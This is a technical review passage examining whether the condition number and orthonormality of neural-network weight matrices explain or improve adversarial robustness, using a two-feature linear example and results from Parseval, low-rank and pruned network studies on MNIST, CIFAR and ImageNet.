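Singh and colleagues describe a second problem that ill-conditioned weights can cause. Let v be the input direction that a matrix W stretches least, with length one, and let u be the corresponding output direction. Moving the input a distance t along v gives

W(x + t·v) = Wx + t · σ_min · u

If σ_min is close to zero, even a large t hardly changes the layer's output. The network may then give the same confident answer for an image that looks very different, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

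They demonstrated this on an MNIST picture of a zero, using a fully connected network and t = 20. This is a large change, since an all-white MNIST image has an ℓ2 length of only 28. The ordinary network's confidence that the picture showed a zero stayed at 0.999, while that of a network trained with the penalty dropped to 0.105. The change pushed many pixel values outside the permitted range, so they also tested a version clipped to values between 0 and 1. On that version, the ordinary network's confidence was 0.916 and the penalized network's was 0.454.

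The comparison uses a single image and may favour the penalised network. Both networks received the same altered picture, so the direction v presumably came from the ordinary network's weights. A change along the penalised network's own least-stretched direction might have left its confidence high as well.

Orthonormal weights can't remove this problem from a layer with fewer outputs than inputs. If a layer has 784 inputs and 100 outputs, its input can change along at least 684 perpendicular directions without affecting the outputs, even if the rows of its weight matrix are orthonormal and the matrix's non-zero singular values therefore all equal 1. Behrmann and colleagues trained an MNIST network whose first layer had 100 ReLU units, then altered a picture of a 3 until it looked like a 6 and, in another version, like a 4. All 100 units gave exactly the same outputs for the three pictures,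 so the network had to classify them all the same way.

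## Does the condition number measure vulnerability?

An attacker has to close the margin to change a network's decision. The condition number κ of a weight matrix measures how unevenly the matrix stretches its input directions, and the spectral norm measures the most that it stretches any of them, but neither includes the margin. The guarantee described earlier divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant. Feng and colleagues use a sharper version, which uses the Lipschitz constant of the gap between two scores, measured near the input. When the scores are linear, this version gives the exact distance to the boundary between the two classes.

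### Two features, six classifiers

Suppose that every input has two features and belongs to class +1 or class −1. The class averages are (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The class averages are therefore farther apart in the first feature, but that feature also varies much more within each class. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of its score, a weighted sum of the two features.

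The most accurate linear classifier sets each weight to the feature's average divided by its variance, which gives (1, 20). For class +1, its score has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, so it is positive 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε can lower the score by up to ε times the length of the weight vector. With ε = 0.25 this is 5.006, slightly more than the average score, and accuracy falls to 49.9%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 84.1% clean accuracy and 77.3% robust accuracy. The second feature is useful and non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because the attacker can move its average for class +1 from 0.2 to −0.05.

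Each classifier in the table below multiplies the two features by a diagonal matrix and adds the results, which is the same as using a readout layer with weights (1, 1). The distance is from a class average to the decision boundary, and the robust accuracy is for ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 0.25.

| Diagonal of the matrix | κ | Spectral norm | Distance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
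| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 88.4% | 80.0% |
| 100, 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.85 | 88.4% | 80.0% |
| 1, 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| 1, 0 | infinite | 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 20, 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.01 | 84.4% | 77.6% |
| 1, 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 98.7% | 49.9% |

Raising the spectral norm from 1 to 100 doesn't change accuracy if κ stays at 1, because every score grows by the same factor. The matrix with 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal has a κ of 100, but it amplifies nothing and its classifier is fairly robust. The last two matrices have the same κ and spectral norm, but under attack one classifier loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy and the other loses 49. The vulnerable classifier's matrix stretches the direction in which the two classes lie close together.

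### One classifier, many condition numbers

The vulnerable classifier multiplies the input by a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 20, then applies a readout of (1, 1). An identity matrix followed by a readout of (1, 20) computes the same score for every input, so it has the same predictions and the same adversarial examples, but its first layer has a κ of 1 instead of 20. A first layer with diagonal entries 1 and 1,000 and a readout of (1, 0.02) also computes the same score, with a κ of 1,000. Multiplying the readout by a positive number changes neither κ nor the vulnerability.

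Dividing the readout vector (1, 20) by its length, about 20.02, gives a row of length one. If the first layer is the identity, both layers then have orthonormal rows, and the whole classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The average score for class +1 shrinks from 5 to 0.25, but robust accuracy is still 49.9%.

ReLU networks have some of the same freedom. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's output stays the same, but the κ of both layers can change. When Singh and colleagues compare the κ of networks trained in different ways, part of the difference may therefore come from rescaling that has no effect on predictions.

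The theoretical argument of Feng and colleagues for heavily pruned networks has a related weakness. They prove that

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W)

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between two scores and ‖W‖ is the norm of the weights. They infer that pruning, which reduces ‖W‖, drives κ up until it limits robustness more than L does. For a single layer, however, the gap between two scores can change by at most 2‖W‖ per unit of input. The left side is then never more than 1 and κ is never less than 1, so the inequality holds for every matrix and doesn't show that pruning raises κ.

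They also point out that pruning can leave a row or column of zeros, which makes κ infinite. The classifier that uses only the first feature has such a matrix, yet it is robust because it drops the fragile feature. Their pruned networks did lose robust accuracy as κ rose, but pruning also reduces a network's capacity, and they note that earlier work on adversarial training found capacity to be crucial for robustness.

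### The ill-conditioned matrix in the data

The best classifier gives the second feature a large weight because the feature varies so little within each class. The covariance matrix Σ of the data, which records the variance of each feature and how the features vary together, has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its κ is 100. The most accurate weights are Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the average of class +1, and Σ⁻¹ stretches μ most in the directions where the data vary least. A network can divide these weights among its layers in many ways, but it must keep the factor of 20 to be this accurate.

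Ilyas and colleagues analyse this kind of data for any number of features d. Their classifier estimates the average and covariance of each class and picks the class under which the input is more probable. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when an input is improbable under its own class. In their first theorem, the attacker may make a change of any size but pays a penalty for larger ones, set by a constant C. If the variances along the principal directions are σ₁ to σ_d, the attack raises the average loss by

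Σᵢ (1 + 1/(C·σᵢ − 1))² − d

For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal, which makes the covariance a multiple of the identity matrix. In the two-feature example with C = 200, the attack raises the loss by 3.01. If both variances were 0.505, which keeps the total the same, the attack would raise the loss by only 0.04. The best classifier for those data would have 92.4% clean accuracy and 86.1% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25.

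The theorem concerns loss, and loss can rise without any change in the prediction. The attack that raises the loss most pushes each input further from the average of its own class, even if that is also away from the other class. The formula also doesn't contain the class averages. If the second feature had an average of 0 in both classes, the best classifier would ignore it and be as robust as the first feature allows, but the formula would still give 3.01. Uneven variance makes a classifier vulnerable only if a direction with little variance also helps to predict the label.

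Their second theorem describes what a classifier learns if it trains against attacks. It learns the true class averages, but the covariance it learns is

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With no attacker, λ is infinite and Σ_r equals Σ. As the budget grows, the learned covariance moves towards a multiple of the identity. The proof uses a slightly easier problem, in which the budget limits the average squared size of the changes instead of the size of each one. The difference disappears as the number of features grows.

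At a budget of 0.25, the formula replaces the variances of 1 and 0.01 by about 1.16 and 0.11, so κ falls from 100 to about 10. The weights become roughly (1, 2) after rescaling. A classifier with these weights has 91.5% clean accuracy and 79.5% robust accuracy, a loss of 7 points of clean accuracy and a gain of about 30 points of robust accuracy. The angle between its gradient and the line between the class averages falls from 76° to 52°. Ilyas and colleagues prove a similar result for the worst choice of class averages, and connect it with the observation that the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

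In this setting, adversarial training improves the conditioning of the classifier's estimate of the data's covariance, not of any layer's weight matrix. Ill-conditioning of this kind could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks trained on the same data can have quite different weight matrices and still both be sensitive in the directions where the classes differ and the data vary little. Photographs are more complicated than this example, since Goh found no single principal direction of CIFAR-10 that is both predictive and fragile.

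### Layer norms in robust networks

Much of the work on Lipschitz constants attributes vulnerability to large layer norms. The reasoning is that large norms give the network a large Lipschitz constant, which makes its output change steeply around real images. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) prove that a ReLU network can have layers with arbitrarily large norms and still have a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the first step can fail. For example, if one layer multiplies a number by 100 and the next multiplies it by −100, with ReLU after each, the output is always 0.

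The second step can fail because the steep parts of a function may lie where there are no images. If images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because it can be flat around every image and change sharply in between.

They then measured layer norms in four convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. They used the ℓ∞ norm, which is the most a layer can amplify a change when both input and output are measured by their largest entry. The norms in the robust networks were at least about as large as in the ordinary ones, and clearly larger for the ResNet and SENet architectures. These measurements have the same problem as κ. ResNets, for instance, usually rescale each convolution's output with batch normalisation, so the convolution's norm alone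 does not determine how much the network amplifies a change.

Limiting the norms directly gave mixed results. In one experiment, Liang and Huang capped every singular value of each layer during ordinary training, then used AutoAttack to attack the networks with small perturbations of at most 1/255 in ℓ∞ norm.

| Architecture | No cap | Cap at 2.0 | Cap at 1.0 | Cap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 48.8% |
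| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 39.8% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 37.4% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 27.7% |

The tightest cap on the largest singular value lowered robust accuracy for all four architectures. At 4/255, every network had negligible robust accuracy at every cap. The cap doesn't constrain the small singular values, so these results don't test orthonormal weights, but they are evidence against the idea that smaller layer norms are enough to make a network robust.

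### Sensitivity of the whole network

The distance to the boundary depends on the function that all the layers compute together. For small changes, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) approximates the length of the shortest ℓ2 change that fools a network as

minimum over k of (z_c − z_k) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_k‖₂

where z_c is the score of the correct class, z_k is the score of another class, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. This is the margin divided by how fast it can shrink near that image. Moving factors from one layer to another leaves it unchanged, and for the linear classifiers above it is exact.

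Measurements support the part about gradients. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports a one-to-one relationship between a network's vulnerability and the average size of its loss gradient with respect to the input. Small gradients can also be a sign of gradient masking, so how far to trust this relationship depends on how reliable the attacks used to measure vulnerability are.

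Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, explain why attacks depend on local stretching. The Jacobian is the matrix of the gradients of all the scores at an image. Its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, is the most that a tiny change to the image can move the scores, relative to the size of the change. Each step of a PGD attack multiplies a change by the Jacobian and then by its transpose. The standard method for finding a matrix's largest singular value does the same thing, so the attack moves towards the direction that the network stretches most at that image.

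They prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian's norm at the training images, if the attacker tries to move the scores as far as possible from their values on the clean image. When changes to the image and the scores are both measured in ℓ2, that norm is the spectral norm. The proof relies on treating the network as linear around each image. In experiments, adversarial changes aligned with the most stretched directions, and adversarial training reduced the Jacobian's singular values. This supports the idea that attackers exploit strong stretching, but it concerns how the whole network stretches changes to a particular image, which doesn't depend on the smallest singular value. Adversarial training could therefore reduce the local stretching while raising the κ of individual layers, as it did in the networks of Singh and colleagues.

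Some researchers prefer to measure relative changes for the whole network, as κ does for a matrix. Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network may shrink all its inputs so much that a small absolute change in the output is large compared with the output itself. They attacked AlexNet and another image classifier, VGG-19, on 16,500 ImageNet photographs, and divided the relative change in the scores by the relative change in the image. The ratio averaged about 100 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, and was at least 12 for every image. The attacks changed the images by about a thousandth of their length on average, so a typical attack changed the scores by about a tenth of their length. Neither network was robust, so these measurements can't show whether more robust networks have lower ratios.

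At a single image x, the worst-case relative change is

μ(x) = ‖J(x)‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖F(x)‖

where F(x) is the list of scores and J(x) is the Jacobian. Savostianova and colleagues call this the local condition number of the network. For a linear classifier with a single score, it equals the length of the input divided by its distance from the boundary. At the class average in the two-feature example, it is 4.1 for the weights (1, 20) and 1.0 for the classifier that uses only the first feature, so here it does identify the vulnerable one. With more classes, the link is looser, because ‖F(x)‖ is the overall size of the scores and not the margin. Adding 100 to every score would greatly reduce μ without changing any decision.

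Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, tested whether μ predicts how easily an image can be attacked. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 tanh units on MNIST and took 1,000 correctly classified images. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce any wrong answer, taking 30 small steps with a new linear approximation of the network at each step. The size of the change relative to the image had a correlation of −0.52 with μ, so images with a larger μ tended to need smaller changes. When each pixel could change only in proportion to its own value, which leaves the blank background unchanged, the correlations with the corresponding condition number were only −0.33 and −0.34 for two versions of the attack. Beerens and Higham suggest that these correlations were weaker because the attacks needed larger changes, for which the linear approximation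 is less accurate.

A correlation of −0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between images. Part of it may come from how the two quantities are calculated, because a longer image raises μ and lowers the relative size of the attack. On the other hand, a correlation coefficient can understate a curved relationship like the one the theory predicts, in which doubling μ halves the distance. The study compares images within one network, so it doesn't show that networks with a lower average μ are more robust.

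### Directions that hardly affect the output

A large κ can come from a small σ_min as well as from a large σ_max. When σ_min is small, large changes to the input along a weakly stretched direction hardly affect the output, as with the altered picture of a zero that Singh and colleagues tested.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for such changes in ImageNet classifiers. Their method starts with one photograph, say of a goose, and moves it in small steps towards another, say of a Scottish terrier. At each step, it removes the part of the move that lies along the gradient of the loss, because that part would change the network's confidence. If confidence still drops, it makes a small correction. The final image looks almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence.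 This worked for every pair among five photographs, with both an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

An image classifier has far fewer scores than input values, so, like a single layer with fewer outputs than inputs, it must be insensitive to some changes in its input. If κ includes the resulting zero singular values, the κ of the Jacobian is infinite for vulnerable and robust networks alike. Robust training can increase this insensitivity. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe earlier work on an MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, meaning that it classified 87% of test images correctly with a proof that no change within the budget could alter the prediction. Other researchers found changes within this budget that made people see a different digit, and the network's predictions then matched people's labels on only 60% of the images.

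Small singular values can also make a network appear more robust in tests than it is. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, studied autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. In layers with singular values near zero, the gradient that guides the attack almost vanishes before it reaches the input, so the attack stalls. An attack that also used gradients from intermediate layers did much more damage to the most ill-conditioned autoencoder, but usually did little more to the better-conditioned ones.

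If the same thing happens in classifiers, weak attacks would tend to hide the harm from ill-conditioning. This effect could not explain why Singh and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy under FGSM, because lowering κ should have made the attack more effective. But it might explain some of the apparent robustness of their adversarially trained networks, which had the highest κ.

### What remains in deep networks

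In the linear example, the readout can undo any constraint on the first layer. In a deep network, a later layer can't in general reverse an earlier one, because there is a ReLU between them. Making every layer orthonormal therefore rules out some functions that an unconstrained network of the same size could compute.

A network with orthonormal weights can't represent functions whose output changes by a large amount over a short distance. If two training images lie 0.01 apart and have different labels, a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can differ by at most 0.01 between them, so if it classifies both correctly, their margins add up to at most 0.01. Nakkiran's network became vulnerable by fitting mislabelled black and white images, and under this limit it would have gained very little from fitting them. Orthonormal weights could therefore protect against some adversarial bugs.

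This protection comes from the spectral norm. Savostianova and colleagues note that any matrix whose singular values are all equal has a κ of 1, whatever their size. Ten layers that each double their input therefore all have a κ of 1, but together they amplify a change 1,024 times. The small singular values matter for training. According to Savostianova and colleagues, scaling each layer down until its norm is 1 can make the gradients vanish, and promoting orthogonality reduces the Lipschitz constant more effectively.

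Limiting the norm of the whole classifier can also change which features it learns, even when it could still represent the vulnerable solution. Suppose training on the two-feature data maximizes only the average score for the correct class, as in the simple loss of Ilyas and colleagues, and the weight vector must have length one. The best weights are then proportional to the class average, (1, 0.2), and give 85.1% clean accuracy and 78.4% robust accuracy. Relying on the second feature no longer helps, because its class average is only a fifth of the first's and the classifier can't amplify it without reducing the weight on the first. The limit must cover the readout, because if it applied only to the first layer, the readout could still supply the factor of 20.

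## Do penalties that favour orthonormal weights improve robustness under attack?

Singh and colleagues tested their penalty on two small greyscale datasets, mostly with FGSM. Others have tried similar penalties on larger networks and colour photographs, some with stronger attacks. Whether these penalties improve robustness depends heavily on the attack and on whether the network also had adversarial training.

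### Parseval networks

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known version of the idea and came a year before Singh and colleagues' penalty. It tries to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1, to limit how much an attack can raise the loss. If the network has Lipschitz constant Λ and the loss function has constant λ, an attacker with budget ε can raise the average loss by at most λ·Λ·ε. For cross-entropy in the ℓ2 norm, λ is at most √2, so with Λ = 1 and ε = 0.5 the attacker can raise the average loss by at most 0.71.

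To control each layer's spectral norm, they keep the rows of its weight matrix close to orthonormal. (Mathematicians call such a matrix a Parseval tight frame.) The penalty for a layer is

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Minimising this fully after every training step would be slow and might undo what the step had learned. Cisse and colleagues instead take a single gradient step on the penalty after each ordinary update:

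W ← (1 + β)·W − β·W·Wᵀ·W

This correction leaves the matrix's principal directions unchanged and replaces each singular value σ with σ + βσ(1 − σ²). Values above 1 shrink, values between 0 and 1 grow, and 1 stays the same. With β = 0.0003, the setting for CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.9982. Each change is tiny, but training applies the correction about 78,000 times. In a fully connected network trained this way, the singular values clustered tightly around 1, while ordinary training left them widely spread.

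Convolutional layers need extra treatment because they read overlapping patches, and each input value appears in several of them. In one dimension, a filter of width 3 uses each value up to three times, which can multiply the length of a change to the input by √3 even if the filter matrix is orthonormal. Cisse and colleagues divide the layer's output by this factor.

The other case is the residual sum, in which a block adds its input x to its computed output g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve such blocks in a row can amplify a change in the input by a factor of up to 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x), where α is learned and stays between 0 and 1, so the block's constant is at most 1 when g's is 1.

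The correction applies only to hidden layers. The output layer has ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights but can still let the layer amplify a fragile feature, as the readout did in the two-feature example.

Cisse and colleagues attacked wide residual networks with FGSM and measured the size of each change relative to the image's L2 norm. The table gives accuracy for changes of 1.0% and 2.2% of that norm. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5, a 2.2% change alters each pixel by roughly 3/255, well below the usual limit of 8/255.

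| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 1.0% | CIFAR-10, 2.2% | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 1.0% | CIFAR-100, 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% | 79.7% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| Orthonormal weights | 95.8% | 78.8% | 61.4% | 81.1% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Orthonormal weights and averaging | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Adversarial | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 79.2% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
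| Adversarial, orthonormal weights | 95.6% | 87.0% | 85.2% | 80.3% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| Adversarial, orthonormal weights and averaging | 96.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% | 80.2% | 58.9% | 39.6% |

Without adversarial training, the full method raised accuracy under FGSM by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 points on CIFAR-100 at the 1.0% level, and slightly improved clean accuracy. Orthonormal weights without the averaging did worse than ordinary training at the 2.2% level on both datasets. So some of the benefit came from the averaging, which limits the Lipschitz constant but does not affect the condition number of any weight matrix.

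Adversarial training alone beat the full method alone in all four tests under attack. Combining the two made little difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the combination gained 2 points at an attack strength of 1.0% but lost 12 at 2.2%. These adversarially trained networks were trained on one-step examples and tested with a one-step attack. Accuracy measured this way can be far too high, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network showed.

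Cisse and colleagues also measured how many dimensions a fully connected network's activations occupy. Capturing 99% of the variance in the third hidden layer took 81.9% of the dimensions in the Parseval network, but 0.4% in the adversarially trained network and 0.5% in the one trained with weight decay. They remark that adversarial training apparently achieves robustness in a different way from Parseval training.

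### When weight penalties mislead an attack

Later penalties mostly dropped the averaging and kept some form of ‖WᵀW − I‖². *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) lists several of these "soft" methods, including a double version that applies the penalty to both rows and columns and a version that penalises the largest overlap between columns. Soft penalties are easy to add to an existing network, but they can't guarantee a limit on its singular values.

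A change in the weights can also make an attack fail without making the network robust. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identified three ways this happens in networks with no deliberate defence.

Croce and Hein found that the loss of a very confident network can be so close to zero that its gradient is useless to an attacker. Networks trained without any penalty on their weights are especially prone to this, because large weights produce large margins. Lee and Chandrakasan address the problem by computing the loss for the runner-up class instead of the correct one, which makes the loss large again.

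Another problem is that ReLU units switch on or off as the attack changes the image, so the gradient at the original image no longer describes the network at the altered one. In a small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units. It also changed which input was largest, and therefore passed on, in 20.6% of the max-pooling units. The remedy is to compute the gradient with smooth substitutes for ReLU and max-pooling.

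Third, some networks take more attack steps to fool. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with weight decay that grew stronger during training. Under five steps of PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network without weight decay. After 100 steps, its accuracy was below 0.1%. The attack found more adversarial examples with the same computation when it started in a direction where the loss is sharply curved.

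They then compared several penalties on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. PGD used nine gradient computations. "Corrected" means the attack included their remedies.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Corrected FGSM | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.65% | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0% |
| Weight decay | 93.64% | 31.47% | 20.31% | 0.02% |
| Growing weight decay | 91.52% | 47.83% | 36.46% | 0.63% |
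| Spectral norms set to 1 | 87.34% | 31.50% | 9.86% | 2.25% |
| Orthonormality penalty | 93.47% | 27.19% | 13.25% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.75% | 24.93% | 23.18% | 12.79% |
| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 67.62% | 66.46% | 64.82% |

The orthonormality penalty seems to add about 5 points of accuracy under plain FGSM. Correcting the attack for gradient masking halves the penalised network's accuracy but lowers the unpenalised network's by even more, so the difference grows to 7 points. Masking therefore doesn't explain the gain under FGSM. The gain disappears when the attack takes more steps, as PGD does, because both networks then misclassify practically every image. Ordinary weight decay, which does nothing to equalise the singular values, did better than the orthonormality penalty under both versions of FGSM.

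Under PGD, networks trained with penalties on weights are all far less accurate than those trained adversarially. The best of these penalties, which sets the spectral norms to 1, reaches 2.25% accuracy, compared with 64.82% for adversarial training. Even the penalty on input gradients, which acts on the whole network's sensitivity to the image, reaches only 12.79%.

These results support only limited conclusions about orthonormality. Lee and Chandrakasan point out that their penalty is not full Parseval training, and some of the methods behaved differently on other architectures and datasets. The test at 4/255, where accuracy was near 0%, could also miss a small improvement, such as a network withstanding 1.5/255 instead of 1/255. Singh and colleagues' gain under BIM on MNIST suggests an improvement of that kind.

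### Low-rank networks

If ill-conditioning matters anywhere, it should matter in compressed networks, where it can become extreme. Low-rank compression replaces a large weight matrix by a product of three smaller ones,

W = U·S·Vᵀ

in which S is a small square matrix with r rows. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, choosing r = 64 removes 73% of the weights. If U and V have orthonormal columns, the nonzero singular values of W are exactly those of S, so controlling the conditioning of S is enough.

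Savostianova and colleagues found that the condition numbers of low-rank layers grow drastically during training on MNIST, while those of the full network grow moderately. To prevent this, they clip the singular values of S after each update, moving any outliers into a narrow band around the root mean square so that the condition number κ is at most 1 + τ for a chosen tolerance τ. For example, singular values of 3 and 0.1 have a root mean square of 2.12, and clipping with τ = 0.1 changes them to 2.22 and 2.02. The layer now has a κ of 1.1, but it still more than doubles every change within the directions it keeps. The method therefore tests the effect of the condition number more specifically than Parseval training, which also holds the spectral norm near 1.

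The tests used FGSM on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The largest perturbation budget was 0.006, or about 1.5/255. "Unconstrained" refers to the simplest low-rank method, which trains two factors without an orthonormality constraint.

| Network | Weights removed | Clean | FGSM, 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary training | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Full, κ = 1 (Cayley SGD) | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
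| Full, κ = 1 (projected SGD) | 0% | 85.8% | 41.2% |
| Low-rank, unconstrained | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Low-rank, κ = 1 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Low-rank, κ ≤ 1.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Low-rank, κ ≤ 1.5 | 50% | 90.0% | 48.8% |
| Low-rank, unconstrained | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| Low-rank, κ = 1 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| Low-rank, κ ≤ 1.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
| Low-rank, κ ≤ 1.5 | 80% | 88.8% | 37.9% |

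Controlling κ helped the low-rank networks at both levels of compression, but a lower κ didn't always improve robustness. With half the weights removed, accuracy under attack was more than 10 points lower when κ was exactly 1 than when it could be as high as 1.1. With 80% removed, it was about 5 points higher. In the full networks, two training methods that hold κ at 1 gave slightly lower accuracy under attack than ordinary training. Clipping may help low-rank networks mainly by preventing the very large singular values that, according to Savostianova and colleagues, these networks develop to compensate for their missing weights.

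Schotthöfer and colleagues replaced the clipping by a penalty,

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖, where α² is the average squared singular value of S

Parseval's penalty pulls every singular value towards 1. This one pulls them towards each other, whatever their size. They prove that

κ(S) ≤ exp( R(S) / (√2 · σ_min²) )

For singular values of 1.1 and 0.9, the upper bound on the condition number κ is 1.28, and the true value is 1.22. For singular values of 3 and 0.1, κ is 30, but the bound is about 10¹⁹⁵. The penalty therefore guarantees good conditioning only when the singular values are already close together.

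They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, again without adversarial training, and attacked them with a one-step method. The first row below uses UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs in 21 classes. The compressed VGG networks have lost about 95% of their weights, and the compressed vision transformers about 75%.

| Dataset and network | Full | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
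| UC Merced, VGG-16 | 54.96% | 43.39% | 53.30% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 34.97% | 28.74% | 32.77% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 31.76% | 21.59% | 30.77% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 32.09% | 30.32% | 38.05% |

The budget was 0.3 throughout. For the VGG networks, the penalty recovered most of the robustness lost to compression, but did not make the compressed networks more robust than the full ones. Singular values are reported for one layer of the VGG-16 on UC Merced, where compression without the penalty raised both κ, from 1.97 to 3.38, and the largest singular value (the spectral norm), from 1.86 to 2.78. Either increase could account for the lost robustness.

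A more direct test used an uncompressed VGG-16 on UC Merced. At the best of six penalty strengths, accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 54.96% to 68.01%. The three strongest penalties raised accuracy, but the three weakest lowered it, in one case to 48.89%. Because the penalty does not directly limit the spectral norm, this is some of the better evidence that making the singular values more equal can by itself improve robustness, at least against a one-step attack.

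Schotthöfer and colleagues used a one-step attack that is weaker than ordinary FGSM. They divide the gradient by its largest entry instead of taking the sign of each entry, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full budget. They also used a five-step attack called Mixup, whose results overstate robustness. With the same penalty strength, the compressed VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 kept 81.26% accuracy under Mixup at a budget of 0.75, but only 32.77% under the one-step attack at 0.3. Both attacks clip the change to each pixel at the stated budget, so every change allowed at 0.3 is also allowed at 0.75, and Mixup must have missed many adversarial examples.

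In a transfer test on UC Merced, the team made adversarial examples for the full VGG-16 and tested the compressed networks on them. At a perturbation budget of 1.0, accuracy was 33.23% for the full network, 76.00% for the low-rank network and 84.76% for the penalised low-rank network. Most of the protection came from the compressed network having different weights from the attacked network, and the penalty added about 9 points.

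### Pruned networks

Feng and colleagues proposed a penalty to keep κ low in pruned networks, in which most weights are zero. They tested it on adversarially trained networks using AutoAttack.

The inequality between the Lipschitz constant L and κ holds for any single layer, so it doesn't show that pruning raises κ. It doesn't show this for a whole network either, because the proof treats the network as one linear map. For the matrix with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal, the plain bound L ≤ 2‖W‖ gives L ≤ 6, while the theorem gives the weaker bound L ≤ 180. Shrinking ‖W‖ doesn't force κ up either, because dividing W by ten also divides L by ten.

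The penalty itself is

Σ log( τ + ‖W‖_F² )

summed over the layers, where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights and τ is a small constant. Feng and colleagues call it a condition number constraint, but its gradient is a multiple of W. A step along that gradient shrinks all the singular values of a layer by the same proportion and leaves κ exactly as it was. The penalty is a form of weight decay that acts more strongly, in relative terms, on layers with small weights. If it lowers κ, it does so indirectly, by changing what the rest of training does.

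All the networks were trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The table gives results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, attacked with 10 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

| Weights removed | PGD, no penalty | PGD, penalty | AutoAttack, no penalty | AutoAttack, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
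| 90% | 55.25% | 57.63% | 49.92% | 54.09% |
| 95% | 51.37% | 56.32% | 45.61% | 53.54% |

The gains are larger under AutoAttack than under PGD. Gradient masking would produce the opposite pattern, so the gains are probably real. At 95% pruning, two competing methods reached about 47.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Feng and colleagues also plot lower condition numbers for their networks than for the competing methods' networks. Lower condition numbers correlate with higher robust accuracy here, but the penalty is on the size of the weights, and the smaller weights may have caused the improvement.

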